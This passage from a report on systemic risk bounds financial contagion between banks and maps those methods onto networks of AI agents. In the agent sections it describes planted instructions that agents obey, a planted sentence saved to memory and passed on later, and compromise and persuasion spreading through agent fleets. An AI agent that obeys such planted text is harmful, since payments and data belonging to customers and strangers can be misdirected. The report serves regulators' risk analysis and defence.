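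The German data offer some support. Anand, Craig and von Peter lowered every bank's capital ratio and then let each of the 1,779 banks fail in turn. Most failures didn't spread in the true network, but the worst brought down more than 1,200 other banks. The sparsest network almost always overstated contagion. For example, when lenders lost 10% of each bad loan, they report contagion involving 72 banks in the sparsest network, 6 in the true one and 4 under maximum entropy. They recommend using the sparsest and maximum-entropy estimates as a range.

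A worst-case bound has to hold in every case, though, so "almost always" isn't good enough. They found that fewer links sometimes protected part of the system from complete collapse, because losses could not reach some banks.

The number of loans doesn't determine how far failures spread. In the three-bank example with a threshold of 8 billion and no reports, every compatible network has all six loans, yet no failure spreads when *x* is 5 and every bank fails when *x* is 7.

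Equally sparse networks can also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Suppose four banks have each lent and borrowed 10 billion, and one fails and repays nothing. The banks might have spread their loans evenly, lent in a ring (A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A), or split into two pairs, with each bank lending only to its partner.

| Network | Number of loans | Total failures if each bank has capital of 6 | Total failures if each bank has capital of 3 |
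|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Ring | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The ring and the two pairs both have as few links as the totals allow, but every bank fails in the ring and only two fail in the pairs. The even spread is the safest when banks have plenty of capital. When they have little, it is as bad as the ring, because the first failure costs each of the other banks 3.33 billion and they all fail at once.

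*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves a similar result for any number of equal-sized banks with large enough debts to one another. In the model, each bank has some spare cash after paying its outside creditors, such as depositors, and then one bank suffers a shock. The critical size of the shock is the banks' total spare cash, which is 20 billion if 20 banks have 1 billion each to spare.

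When a shock is below the critical size, the ring is the most fragile network and the even spread is the safest. In the even spread, the banks share the loss and have enough cash between them to absorb it, so only the bank that suffered the shock fails. Above the critical size, the even spread becomes as fragile as the ring and every bank fails. Networks made up of weakly connected groups are then safer, because more of the loss falls on the failed bank's depositors and other outside creditors. If several banks suffer shocks at once, the critical size of each shock is smaller.

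These rankings hold both for the average outcome and for the outcome when the shock hits the worst possible bank. The even spread can therefore be the safest network or one of the most fragile, depending on how large a shock the regulator prepares for.

The sparsest network is still a useful stress scenario, and usually a more cautious one than the maximum-entropy network. But it is not necessarily an upper bound, because its amounts are filled in by one particular method and another network compatible with the reports may be worse. Finding a real bound requires searching over the amounts as well as the links.

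### How well do the estimates work on real data?

*The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017) compared seven reconstruction methods on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. The data were confidential, so participants ran the same code on their own data and shared only summary results. Each method received only the totals, and the researchers scored how closely its network resembled the true one.

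Methods that produce sparse networks were best at identifying which loans existed, and the sparsest-network method developed for the German study usually ranked first. This is partly because most possible loans don't exist, so a method that predicts few loans will usually be right. Methods that spread lending more evenly were better at estimating the size of exposures.

The even-spreading methods also did better at ranking banks by DebtRank, a measure of how much damage a bank's failure could do to the others. In DebtRank, unlike in the Furfine test, a bank passes losses to its lenders as soon as its capital starts to fall, even if it never fails.

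Among methods that generate many networks instead of one, a method by Cimini and others clearly performed best. But its networks match the reported totals only on average. *Critical density for network reconstruction* (2023) finds that if the network is sparse enough, a typical network generated by a probabilistic method of this kind no longer matches the totals, so it isn't compatible with the reports. Such methods may still give good estimates, but a regulator can't use them for a worst-case bound without checking each network against the reports.

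Ferracci and Cimini tested whether estimates stay accurate in a crisis. They used overnight loans from 2005 to 2012 on e-MID, an electronic trading platform that covered the Italian market. For each year they generated 1,000 random networks that preserved, on average, each bank's total lending, total borrowing and number of counterparties. A regulator with only aggregate reports wouldn't know the number of counterparties. They compared the risk in these random networks with the risk in the real one.

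Losses through the real network were usually close to those expected under DebtRank, but they diverged in turbulent years. In 2009, after Lehman Brothers failed, a small shock to every bank caused losses about 15% lower than expected. Ferracci and Cimini think banks had become more careful about whom they lent to. In 2012, after the European Central Bank had offered banks three-year loans, losses were about 47% higher than expected, perhaps because banks had become less careful. Their method can't establish either cause. The 2009 gap was about 2.5 standard deviations, but the 2012 gap was only about 1.3, so it could easily be chance.

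The 2012 case is more worrying for a regulator because the estimate was too low. Estimates for individual banks were often wrong even in calm years, since a bank's importance depended on its position in the network.

The gaps almost disappeared when Ferracci and Cimini used the Furfine test, in which a bank does no harm to its lenders until it fails. How much a regulator needs to know about individual loans therefore depends partly on how losses spread. Totals and the number of counterparties may be enough for a good estimate if only failures matter, but the regulator needs to know more about who lent to whom if weakened banks pass on losses before they fail.

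## How are worst-case losses computed, and which reports tighten them most?

In the Furfine test, the analyst chooses in advance what fraction of each loan a lender loses when a bank fails. In reality that fraction depends on how much the failed bank has left, which depends partly on whether its own borrowers pay. If two failed banks owe each other money, the amount each can pay depends on what the other pays.

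### Working out who gets paid

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem with a model built on two rules. A bank that can pay its debts in full does so. A bank that can't hands over everything it has, and its creditors share the money in proportion to what it owes them. In the version that later researchers use to study losses, bank *i* pays

*p*ᵢ = min( *p̄*ᵢ , *c*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ *p*ⱼ )

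where

- *p*ᵢ is the total that bank *i* actually pays
- *p̄*ᵢ is the total that it owes, to other banks and to everyone else
- *c*ᵢ is the value of its outside assets, such as mortgages and cash
- *x*ᵢ is its loss on those assets
- *a*ⱼᵢ is the share of bank *j*'s debts that bank *j* owes to bank *i*, so *a*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ is what *i* receives from *j*.

The payments appear on both sides, so this is a fixed-point equation: a set of payments solves it if putting them into the right-hand side gives the same payments back. A regulator can find the solution by first assuming that everyone pays in full, then calculating what each bank could afford, putting those amounts back in, and repeating. The payments never rise from one round to the next, and they converge to the solution.

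*Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (Feinstein, Pang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four banks. Bank 1 owes 7 to bank 2 and 1 each to banks 3 and 4. Bank 2 owes 3 to every other bank, and banks 3 and 4 each owe 1 to every other bank. Bank 1 has no outside assets, and the other three have 2 each.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Banks 3 and 4 (each) |
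|---|---|---|---|
| Owes | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Can pay, round 1 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 7.89 | 3 |
| Round 3 | 4.63 | 7.89 | 3 |
| Round 4 | 4.63 | 7.60 | 3 |
| Solution | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 |

Bank 1 would fail even if the other banks paid it in full, because they owe it only 5. Bank 2 has assets of 11 on paper and debts of 9, but it fails because bank 1 pays it too little. Bank 2's failure then reduces what bank 1 receives. Bank 1's creditors lose 50% of what it owes them and bank 2's lose 17%, whereas the Furfine test would have applied the same percentage to both.

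Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. Without those conditions there can be more than one. For example, if two banks owe each other 10 and have nothing else, the equation is satisfied whether both pay 10 or both pay nothing. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), assumes that nobody pays anything if no bank has outside assets, and proves that every system then has exactly one solution.

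### A bound without a map

The equation uses every *a*ⱼᵢ, so it requires data on the whole network. In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2013) derived a limit on contagion that uses only the troubled bank's capital *w*ᵢ, its outside assets *c*ᵢ, and the share β*ᵢ* of its debts that it owes to other banks, plus the capital of the banks it might bring down.

Suppose bank *i* loses money on its outside assets and no other bank does. Its loss can bring down every bank in a group *D* only if

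*x*ᵢ ≥ *w*ᵢ + (1/β*ᵢ*) Σⱼ *w*ⱼ, adding up over the banks *j* in *D*.

Bank *i*'s own capital absorbs the first *w*ᵢ of its losses. At most β*ᵢ* of each further euro lost can reduce other banks' capital, because depositors and other outside creditors bear the rest. The part that reaches other banks has to use up the combined capital of all the banks in *D*.

A bank can't lose more than all its outside assets, so it can't bring down the whole group if the group's combined capital is greater than β*ᵢ*(*c*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ), which Glasserman and Young call the bank's contagion index.

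In their example, a central bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four small banks, so its capital is 10. Each small bank has capital of 5. The central bank's debts total 140, of which 40 is owed to other banks, so β is 2/7 and its contagion index is 2/7 × 140 = 40. This exceeds the small banks' combined capital of 20, so the central bank could cause all four to fail, but only if it loses at least 10 + 20/β = 80.

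The limit is exact in this example. After a loss of 80, the central bank has 70 left to cover debts of 140, so it pays half of what it owes. Each small bank then loses 5, which is all its capital, and any larger loss makes all four fail. If the small banks had more than 40 of capital in total, no loss at the central bank could make all four fail.

The limit is much looser for a single small bank. The formula gives 10 + 3.5 × 5 = 27.5, because it allows for the possibility that the central bank owes the whole 40 to that one bank. In the actual network, it still takes a loss of 80 to make the small bank fail. A regulator who also knew from the aggregate report that the small bank had lent only 10 in total could work out the right figure without a map of the network, because the bank can't fail until it loses half of that 10.

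Glasserman and Young applied the formula to data from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. For the 50 largest banks, the contagion index was on average 3.2 times the bank's own capital. A typical bank therefore couldn't bring down a group with more than 3.2 times its capital, no matter how the banks had lent to one another. The data didn't show how much each bank had borrowed from other banks, so Glasserman and Young assumed that it had borrowed as much as it had lent.

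They also compared contagion with the chance that the same banks would all fail from separate losses of their own. Separate losses were the more likely cause for most of the groups they examined. They could not show this when a very large bank might bring down much smaller ones, as with Deutsche Bank and the two smallest German banks in their data, Landesbank Berlin and DekaBank.

Another of their results limits how much the network adds to expected losses across the system. Suppose each bank has at most a probability δ of losing more than its capital on its outside assets. For a wide family of loss distributions, the links between banks then increase expected losses by at most δ/(1 − β⁺), where β⁺ is the largest share of any bank's debts owed to other banks. With δ at 1% and β⁺ at their estimate of 43%, the limit is 1.75%. Because this limit applies to the average, it doesn't rule out a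 rare collapse of the whole system.

### Searching every network at once

Ahn, Chen and Kim (2023), in *Robust Risk Quantification via Shock Propagation in Financial Networks*, wanted a method that could also use named exposures and link information, meaning who is connected to whom without the amounts. They chose a few target banks whose failure would be especially harmful and asked how likely it is, at worst, that at least one of them fails. The method works as follows:

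1. Draw a random loss for every bank's outside assets.
2. For each target, find the arrangement of the unknown debts that would hurt it most.
3. Check whether the damage exceeds the target's capital.
4. Repeat many times and count how often at least one target fails.

The second step is the difficult one. If bankruptcy itself costs nothing, the total damage to target *i* is

Φᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ ζⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ)

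where ζⱼ is the damage that target *i* suffers for each euro by which bank *j*'s losses exceed its capital. Some of that damage is direct, because *j* owes money to the target. The rest arrives through other banks, so ζⱼ can be at most *a*ⱼᵢ + Σₖ *a*ⱼₖζₖ. The method looks for the values of ζ that make Φᵢ as large as possible.

If the regulator doesn't know how much bank *j* owes the target, the worst case is that *j* owes the target all of its unidentified interbank debt. If the regulator knows that amount but not *j*'s other debts, the worst case is that *j* owes all the rest to whichever bank would pass on the most damage to the target. In the central bank example, a loss of 50 exceeds the bank's capital by 40. In the worst case computed from totals alone, a single small bank takes 2/7 of that excess, about 11.4, and fails. In the real network, each of the four small banks loses about 2.9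 and survives.

Picking the most dangerous intermediary requires a yes-or-no choice for each candidate, so the search becomes a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others can only be 0 or 1. With 1,000 random draws and full data on the targets, Ahn and colleagues solved it in 5 seconds for 11 banks and 31 seconds for 80. Their search for the single network with the highest probability of failure took five and a half hours for 80 banks and gave unreliable results.

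The faster method is somewhat more conservative. It can use a different network for every draw and every target, whereas the real network stays the same throughout, so the probability it gives may be higher than in any one compatible network.

### What helped with the German banks

Ahn and colleagues' main test used the 11 German banks from the 2011 stress test, with Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank as the targets. The stress-test data don't include who lent to whom, so they constructed three networks and treated each in turn as the true network. In the complete network, every bank lends to every other. The second network is close to a ring, and the third has a core of four large banks with the others around it. They compared the true risk with the worst case computed from each of seven packages of information.

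| What the regulator knows | How the worst case compares with the true risk |
|---|---|
| The whole network | Identical by definition |
| All loans to and from both targets | Among the closest |
| All loans to and from Deutsche Bank only | Much too high |
| All loans to and from Commerzbank only | Too high, but better than with Deutsche Bank's data |
| All large exposures | Almost identical |
| All links, without amounts | Close in the ring, hardly better than totals in the complete network |
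| Totals only | Much too high |

The paper shows most of these comparisons as charts, but it gives some figures for the network with a core. In the worst case, at least one target failed in 71 of 1,000 draws with totals alone, and in 53 with full data on both targets. The true number can't be higher than 53, because the true network is one of those the method considers.

It probably isn't much lower either. Under the assumed loss distribution, at least one target would fail from its own outside losses alone in about 59 of every 1,000 draws on average. Chance easily explains the difference between 59 and 53 in a sample of this size. Nearly all of the 53 failures would therefore have happened in any network, so the test contained very little contagion to find, and data on the two targets ruled out almost all the contagion that the totals had left possible.

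The gap between the true and worst-case probabilities can be wider when banks depend more on one another. It was as large as 50% in an invented five-bank system where each bank owed 80% of its debts to the others. In a larger test with 80 European banks, Ahn and colleagues chose 15 systemically important banks as targets. Once the regulator had full data on those 15, the worst case fell from 97 failures in 1,000 draws to 83.

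The result for totals depends partly on the method. Ahn and colleagues required each bank's debts to add up to what it owed, but didn't require each bank's loans to add up to what it had lent. With totals alone, the worst case for Deutsche Bank is that the nine non-target banks owe it all their interbank debt, about 408 billion euros, even though it had lent only about 47 billion to the other banks. The worst case for Commerzbank uses the same 408 billion. A regulator who enforced both totals, as in the three-bank example, would often get a tighter bound, so the test probably understates how much aggregate reports can tighten it.

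This also helps explain why data on one target tightened the worst-case estimate so little. Once the regulator sees all of Deutsche Bank's loans, the imaginary billions disappear from Deutsche Bank's worst case, but most of them remain in Commerzbank's, and the failure of either bank counts. Ahn and colleagues think Commerzbank's data helped more because Commerzbank owed a larger share of its debts to other banks, about 6.7% compared with 2.5% for Deutsche Bank.

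The finding about targets still matters because it means a regulator can learn a lot about a few critical banks without detailed reports from all the others. The equivalent for AI agents would be to ask detailed questions about the few that can do serious damage and about who can influence them, and to ask much less about the rest.

Large-exposure reports did well because most loans in the network of only 11 banks exceeded 10% of the lender's capital, so the reports revealed nearly the whole network. Ahn and colleagues found that the reports remained useful with 80 banks, where more loans would fall below the threshold. They advise regulators to weigh the cost of a lower threshold against what it would reveal.

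Link information helps most when few links exist, because each missing link rules out a debt. Real interbank networks are sparse overall, but Ahn and colleagues note that the large banks at the core may lend to one another quite densely. A regulator is most likely to choose these banks as targets.

They also proved that, with link information, the ratio of the logarithms of the worst-case and true probabilities approaches 1 as losses get smaller, provided the banks' losses are independent and large losses are not too rare. This can happen even if one probability always stays twice as high as the other, so the two are only loosely equivalent.

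How much network data a regulator needs also depends on the decision it has to make. Ahn and colleagues calculated how much extra capital the two targets would need for a 95% or 99% chance that both survive. The worst-case amount was close to the true one in most cases, and closer at 99% than at 95%. Very large losses came mainly from the targets' own outside assets, so uncertainty about the network made less difference.

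### How far to trust the bounds

Nobody has compared these seven packages on a real interbank network. The three "true" networks came from a maximum-entropy reconstruction method, and Ahn and colleagues assumed that each bank had borrowed as much from other banks as it had lent to them. The ranking is plausible because it has a clear explanation, but the gaps between packages could be much larger or smaller in a real system. A central bank with complete records, such as Mexico's, could run the same test on real loans.

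A bound can also be correct but too loose for a regulator to act on. Ahn and colleagues tried an older optimisation method that is simpler but more cautious. Given only totals, it produced a worst-case probability of 1 that a target would fail, both for 11 banks and for 80.

To check that their bound was not absurdly high, they generated a million random networks with the same totals their method used. The most dangerous 0.1% of these networks had failure probabilities near the bound, and the rest were safer. Whether a regulator should guard against those rare networks depends on how bad a failure would be.

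A more serious problem is that a limit that holds for every network can still fail if losses spread in ways the model leaves out. Glasserman and Young add bankruptcy costs, such as legal fees and disruption, to the example of the central bank. If each euro that the bank can't pay destroys another 50 cents, a loss of 57 brings down all four small banks, instead of 80. A regulator who relied on the original limit would think the system safe at a loss of 70, when every bank in it would have failed. Stiglitz points out in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* that when defaults are costly, the model may also have several solutions or none.

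Neither model includes fire sales, which spread much of the damage when Archegos collapsed. A complete list of loans between its banks would not have revealed that danger. The basic models also leave out losses that occur before anyone defaults. If investors begin to doubt a bank, the market value of its debts falls, and its creditors have to record a loss. Glasserman and Young cite the Basel Committee's estimate that such markdowns caused about two-thirds of losses from counterparties' credit risk in 2007–09, and defaults caused the rest. They think these markdowns probably matter considerably more than the domino effects that their limits cover.

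The bounds also assume that the reports are accurate. A missing report only enlarges the set of compatible networks, which still includes the true one, but a wrong report can exclude the true network, and then the bound may be too low. *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) shows that small errors in what regulators know about contracts between financial firms can cause large errors in the estimated probability that the whole system fails. Feinstein and colleagues found a milder effect when they varied the loans between European banks. Often the same banks failed in each version, but the amounts they paid could change enough to make a regulator underestimate contagion. A regulator that suspects errors can treat each reported amount as a range, but this loosens the bound.

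Some worst cases are hard to compute. When the network and the losses are known, the payments are easy to find. Eisenberg and Noe showed that this is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. Finding the worst result of a linear programme can be much harder when some of its numbers are uncertain. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming* (Xu and Burer, 2015) cites a proof that one version of this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Ahn and colleagues avoided the difficulty because their worst networks have a simple form, but this might not be possible in a model with fire sales.

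A regulator can use an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the exact value. Xu and Burer replace the hard problem with an easier one whose answer is never below the true maximum, and in every example they tested the two were equal.

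## What in an agent network corresponds to a bank's exposure?

Every method for bounding losses between banks relies on their exposures to one another. An agent network needs an equivalent, and it isn't obvious what it should be. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* warns that the structure of interactions in a financial collapse probably won't occur in any other field, so each term of the analogy needs to be checked separately.

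Agents rarely owe one another anything, but they act on one another's messages. The closest match to a bank's exposure is therefore the most harm an agent could do if another agent sent it malicious or mistaken messages. In the parts purchase, the payment agent can send up to 5,000 euros a day to new accounts without a person's approval, so that amount is its exposure to the purchasing agent.

| In banking | Closest match among agents | What carries over | What breaks |
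|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Agent | Its failure can harm others | A deployer can start or copy an agent in seconds, without a licence |
| Loan | Permission to send messages, data or tasks | It shows who could harm whom | Often nobody records it, and the connection may last seconds |
| Amount owed | Authority the receiving agent can use, and data it can reach | It caps the harm, if software enforces it | It has nothing to do with how much the two agents communicate |
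| Capital | Safeguards, such as human review and the ability to undo actions | More of it means less harm | Safeguards don't add up, and some harm is irreversible |
| Default | Compromise or error | It can start a chain | It may be hidden and temporary |

A bank loses its own money when a borrower fails, but when an agent obeys a planted instruction, the harm may fall on its deployer's customers or a stranger rather than on the deployer. A deployer may therefore have less reason than a bank to keep its exposures small.

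### Money runs out, but messages don't

Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, distinguishes things that spread by transfer from things that spread by replication. Money moves by transfer, so a euro that leaves one account is no longer there. Text spreads by replication, because the sender keeps a copy and can send it again.

This is the most important difference between the two kinds of network, because banks' aggregate reports are useful due to the conservation of money. If bank C has lent 10 billion euros in total and bank A has borrowed 4 billion in total, C can't have lent A more than 4 billion. Now suppose the purchasing agent sent 1,000 messages last month and the payment agent received 200. At most 200 messages went from one to the other, but a single message can redirect a payment, so a total rules out harm only if it is zero.

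Conservation also limits the damage from one failure. If a bank fails owing 10 billion, its creditors can't lose more than 10 billion in total, whoever they are. But a planted sentence doesn't become less effective when it is copied, so if a sales agent copies one into ten invoices, ten payment agents may obey it.

A regulator therefore has to look for limits on what the receiving agents can do. If 40 payment agents each have a hard limit of 5,000 euros a day, a thief can take at most 200,000 euros a day from them without fooling a person, however the messages travel. This makes total authority more useful to report than the total number of messages, which doesn't limit the loss. Conservation of money also limits the loss, because agents that pay from the same account can't together spend more than its balance and overdraft.

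Data are harder to limit. Ten agents that can read the same million customer records put one million records at risk, not ten million. But anyone who obtains the records can copy them, so limiting what each agent may send after that does little to reduce the harm.

### Connections that last for seconds

A purchasing agent might find a supplier's agent, exchange six messages with it and never contact it again. A report of the connections open at the end of each quarter would miss nearly all such dealings.

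Two connections can form a path even if they never exist at the same time. If the purchasing agent saves a planted sentence in its memory on Monday, it can pass the sentence on Friday to an agent it had not yet connected to on Monday. But a message sent on Friday can't contain something that first arrived the following week. A list of all the connections made in a quarter, without times, would therefore include some paths that harm could not have taken, which makes the bound looser but still valid. A snapshot of the connections that exist at one moment would leave out real paths and make the bound too low.

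Permission records avoid much of this problem. A statement that an agent may contact any seller in a particular marketplace stays true as individual connections form and end. But many more possible networks are consistent with that statement than with a list of actual contacts.

### Blast radius instead of exposure

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would not recover, and the exposure at default. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to a single agent:

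EH = PHA × SGH × BR

where

- EH is the expected harm from one session
- PHA is the probability of a harmful action, equal to 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* if the agent takes *T* consequential steps with a chance *h* of harm at each
- SGH is the severity of the harm, equal to its size multiplied by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the chance that someone detects it in time and undoes it
- BR is the blast radius, meaning the records, accounts, systems or money that the action can reach.

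An agent's blast radius corresponds to a bank's exposure. Bank regulators count part of a borrower's unused credit line as exposure, because a borrower in trouble may draw on it. Nagaraj and Lee treat unused permissions the same way, because an attacker may activate them. These permissions would appear in a permission record but not in a log of the agent's normal work.

The three factors tend to get worse together. In an illustrative example, an agent takes 12 steps per session with a 0.4% chance of financial harm at each, so PHA is 4.7%. (Nagaraj and Lee say that doubling the number of steps more than doubles this risk, but their formula gives slightly less than double, 9.2%.) During an attack, the chance per step rises to 18% and PHA to 91%. The chance of undoing the harm falls from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius becomes 2.5 times as large. Expected harm is then about 240 times its normal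 level. In their simulation, attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

To calculate a worst-case bound, a regulator needs the blast radius but not the probability. It also needs to know who can trigger the harm, because blast radius describes one agent, whereas an exposure describes a pair of banks. Suppose anyone who can influence the payment agent can make it spend up to its limit. For 50 such agents, the regulator needs 50 limits and up to 2,450 yes-or-no answers about who can influence whom. For 50 banks, it would need 2,450 amounts. Knowing who is linked to whom may therefore be more useful for agents than for banks, because knowing which banks are linked leaves all the amounts unknown. The exception is an agent whose software sets different limits for different senders.

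### Safeguards are not capital

A euro of capital can absorb a euro of loss from any source. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. Bank losses are all in money, but one agent session might leak a password, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and there is no agreed way to convert these into a single figure. Safeguards aren't interchangeable either. Spare capacity for reviewing payments, for example, doesn't help to restore a deleted database. And unlike lost money, the secrecy of a leaked file can't be restored from a reserve.

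This rules out some of the most convenient banking methods. Glasserman and Young's limit on contagion compares the losses one bank could cause with the combined capital of the banks it might bring down. A regulator can't add up the safeguards of a group of agents to make the same comparison.

Extra safeguards also bring diminishing returns. Nagaraj and Lee simulated the loss that only 1% of sessions would exceed. The first unit of human review reduced that loss by $4,056, but an additional unit near the maximum reduced it by only $589. Review alone let through an irreversible catastrophe in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or 660 a year for a firm that runs a million sessions annually.

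Their proof that prevention is the only remedy for irreversible harm assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. They concede that if review sometimes can, it becomes a partial substitute for prevention. A person who must approve a payment before it is sent can stop it, so the proof is most convincing for checks made afterwards.

A hard spending limit corresponds to the banking rule that caps an exposure at 25% of Tier 1 capital, not to capital itself, because both the limit and the rule prevent a large loss instead of absorbing it.

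### When does a compromise spread?

A bank in the Furfine test fails when its combined losses exceed its capital. An agent has no such threshold, because one message may be enough to compromise it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore model outbreaks with percolation, a model from the study of epidemics. It assumes that every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked and that a compromise crosses each link independently.

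In the model, β = *cq*, where *c* is the average number of links per agent and *q* is the chance that a compromise crosses each link, so a newly compromised agent compromises about β others. If β is 0.8, an outbreak from one agent reaches about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, even in a very large fleet. If β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a fixed fraction *S* of the fleet. An agent escapes only if none of its links to that fraction carries the compromise, which happens with probability e^(−β*S*), so *S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*). *S* is also the chance that an outbreak from one random agent spreads widely. At β = 2, about one in five outbreaks would die out early.

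The threshold helps explain why fewer links or a lower *q* can matter so much, but it isn't a worst-case bound. Suppose 1,000 agents all deal with one central ordering agent and not with one another. The average number of links is just under 2, so if *q* is 0.4, β is about 0.8 and the formula predicts small outbreaks. But if someone compromises the ordering agent, the compromise spreads to about 400 others. To see this risk, a regulator would need to know which agents have unusually many links, not just the averages.

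The calculation has to include persuasion as well as hacking. Nagaraj and Lee add a second set of links for messages, with *c*′ links per agent and a probability *p* that the recipient does what a compromised agent asks. The total becomes β = *cq* + *c*′*p*. If the technical links contribute 0.8 and the messages 0.4, β is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, although it would have stayed contained with the technical links alone. If the messages also contribute 0.8, β is 1.6 and the outbreak can reach 64%.

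Adding the two parts assumes that an agent talked into a harmful action can also pass on a technical attack. If it can pass on only the persuasion, a large outbreak requires one of the two parts to exceed 1 by itself, and both of these examples would stay contained. The values of *q* and *p* have to come from experiments with real agents.

### Failing together with no path between them

The discussion so far concerns harm that travels from one agent to another. The most serious objection to the banking analogy is that many agents may fail together without any contact between them. If a software update makes a model misread invoices, every agent that runs on that model may start making the same mistake, and even a perfect map of the connections between agents would not show this danger.

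Nagaraj and Lee express this in a formula with no network in it. Each agent suffers some harm of its own, averaging μ, and a shared fault adds harm *M* to every agent with probability *p*ₛ. In a large fleet, the average harm per agent in the worst 1 − τ of cases approaches

μ + *M p*ₛ / (1 − τ)

provided *p*ₛ is no larger than 1 − τ and the agents' own faults are independent. With μ = 0.15, *M* = 1, *p*ₛ = 3% and τ = 95%, this gives the 0.75 in the earlier illustration. The agents' own faults average out as the fleet grows, but the shared fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst cases and adds 0.6 however many agents there are. The figures are again illustrative, but the conclusion that fleet size gives no protection holds for any positive *p*ₛ.

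Banks have a similar problem with overlapping portfolios, meaning that they own the same assets, as Archegos's prime brokers did when their fire sale pushed down prices for one another. Poledna, Martínez-Jaramillo and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of systemic risk from overlapping portfolios in the financial system*, measure bank *i*'s indirect exposure to bank *j* as

*X*ᵢⱼ = Σₐ *p*ₐ *S*ᵢₐ *S*ⱼₐ / *N*ₐ

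where *p*ₐ is the price of asset *a*, *N*ₐ is the number of shares that exist, and *S*ᵢₐ and *S*ⱼₐ are the numbers the two banks own. The formula assumes that selling a given fraction of a company's shares reduces the price by that fraction. If two banks each own 20% of a company worth 10 billion euros, a sale by one reduces the price by 20% and costs the other 0.4 billion, even if neither has ever lent to the other.

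They applied this to Mexican banks between 2009 and 2013, using the central bank's complete records of which securities each bank held. Counting only direct exposures understated systemic risk by up to 50%. Mexico's daily record of loans is about as good as any regulator has, but by itself it would have left out much of the risk.

Common exposures can also make direct connections more dangerous. In *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion*, Caccioli, Farmer and colleagues (2013) simulated failures among more than 800 Austrian banks, using real loan data from 2006 to 2008. Loans alone caused few bankruptcies on average, but when the banks also held common assets, the lending network could greatly amplify the damage. Poledna and colleagues note that the portfolio overlaps came from a stylised model. Something similar probably happens with agents, because a planted sentence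 that fools one agent is likely to fool the next if both run on the same model.

Unlike a fire sale, in which each bank's sales hurt the others by lowering the price, a fault in a shared model can cause harm without the agents affecting one another. Cutting the links between agents therefore doesn't help, although taking the model out of service might.

### Is a list of models enough?

The best reply to this objection is that regulators could ask which agents run on which model. The answer would take only one line per agent, and deployers usually know which model they are paying for, though a deployer that buys a finished agent may have to ask its supplier. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that a company's register of agents record each agent's model, along with its prompts, tools and credentials. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report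 from the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, warn that having only a few AI providers can create single points of failure. A list of agents by model would also show which agents would stop working if a provider had an outage.

Asking banks for a list of their borrowers is better than estimating it. In *Reconstructing and stress testing credit networks*, Ramadiah, Caccioli and Fricke (2018) tried to infer from partial data which Japanese companies each bank had lent to. In most cases, the real network was riskier than the reconstructions, including those with the fewest possible links. Reconstructions that sparse usually overstated contagion through loans between German banks, but they did not provide a safe upper limit for contagion through common exposures.

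A list of model names could still make agents look more independent than they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

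Forecasting tests also find correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation ρ are worth about 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, so ten agents on one model are worth about 1.4, and ten on different models only about 2.2.

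These tests measured wrong answers rather than obedience to planted instructions, and two models might share mistaken beliefs but have different security weaknesses. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat different model names as proof that the models fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave and checking whether that predicts the relevant kind of failure.

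What the model does within each agent also matters. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents propose portfolios and review one another's work, and another agent acts as chief investment officer. If all of them run on one model, their seemingly diverse proposals could amount to a single bet. That risk lies mainly in how the agents judge the results, because they calculate the portfolios using conventional software with different methods. A list that gave only the model's name would not show where the risk lies.

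Using different models may not prevent joint failure, even if their errors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they defer to one another more in a crisis. They call this extra deference a conjecture, and nobody has tested it yet.

A regulator can allow for these doubts by using the list to build scenarios and total authority to set the bound. Suppose 200 payment agents each have a hard limit of 5,000 euros a day, and 120 of them run on one model. If that model fails, the agents on it can misdirect at most 600,000 euros a day. But the worst-case bound is 1 million euros a day, because the list can't show that the other 80 agents would be unaffected.

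## How does harm spread between agents in experiments and incidents?

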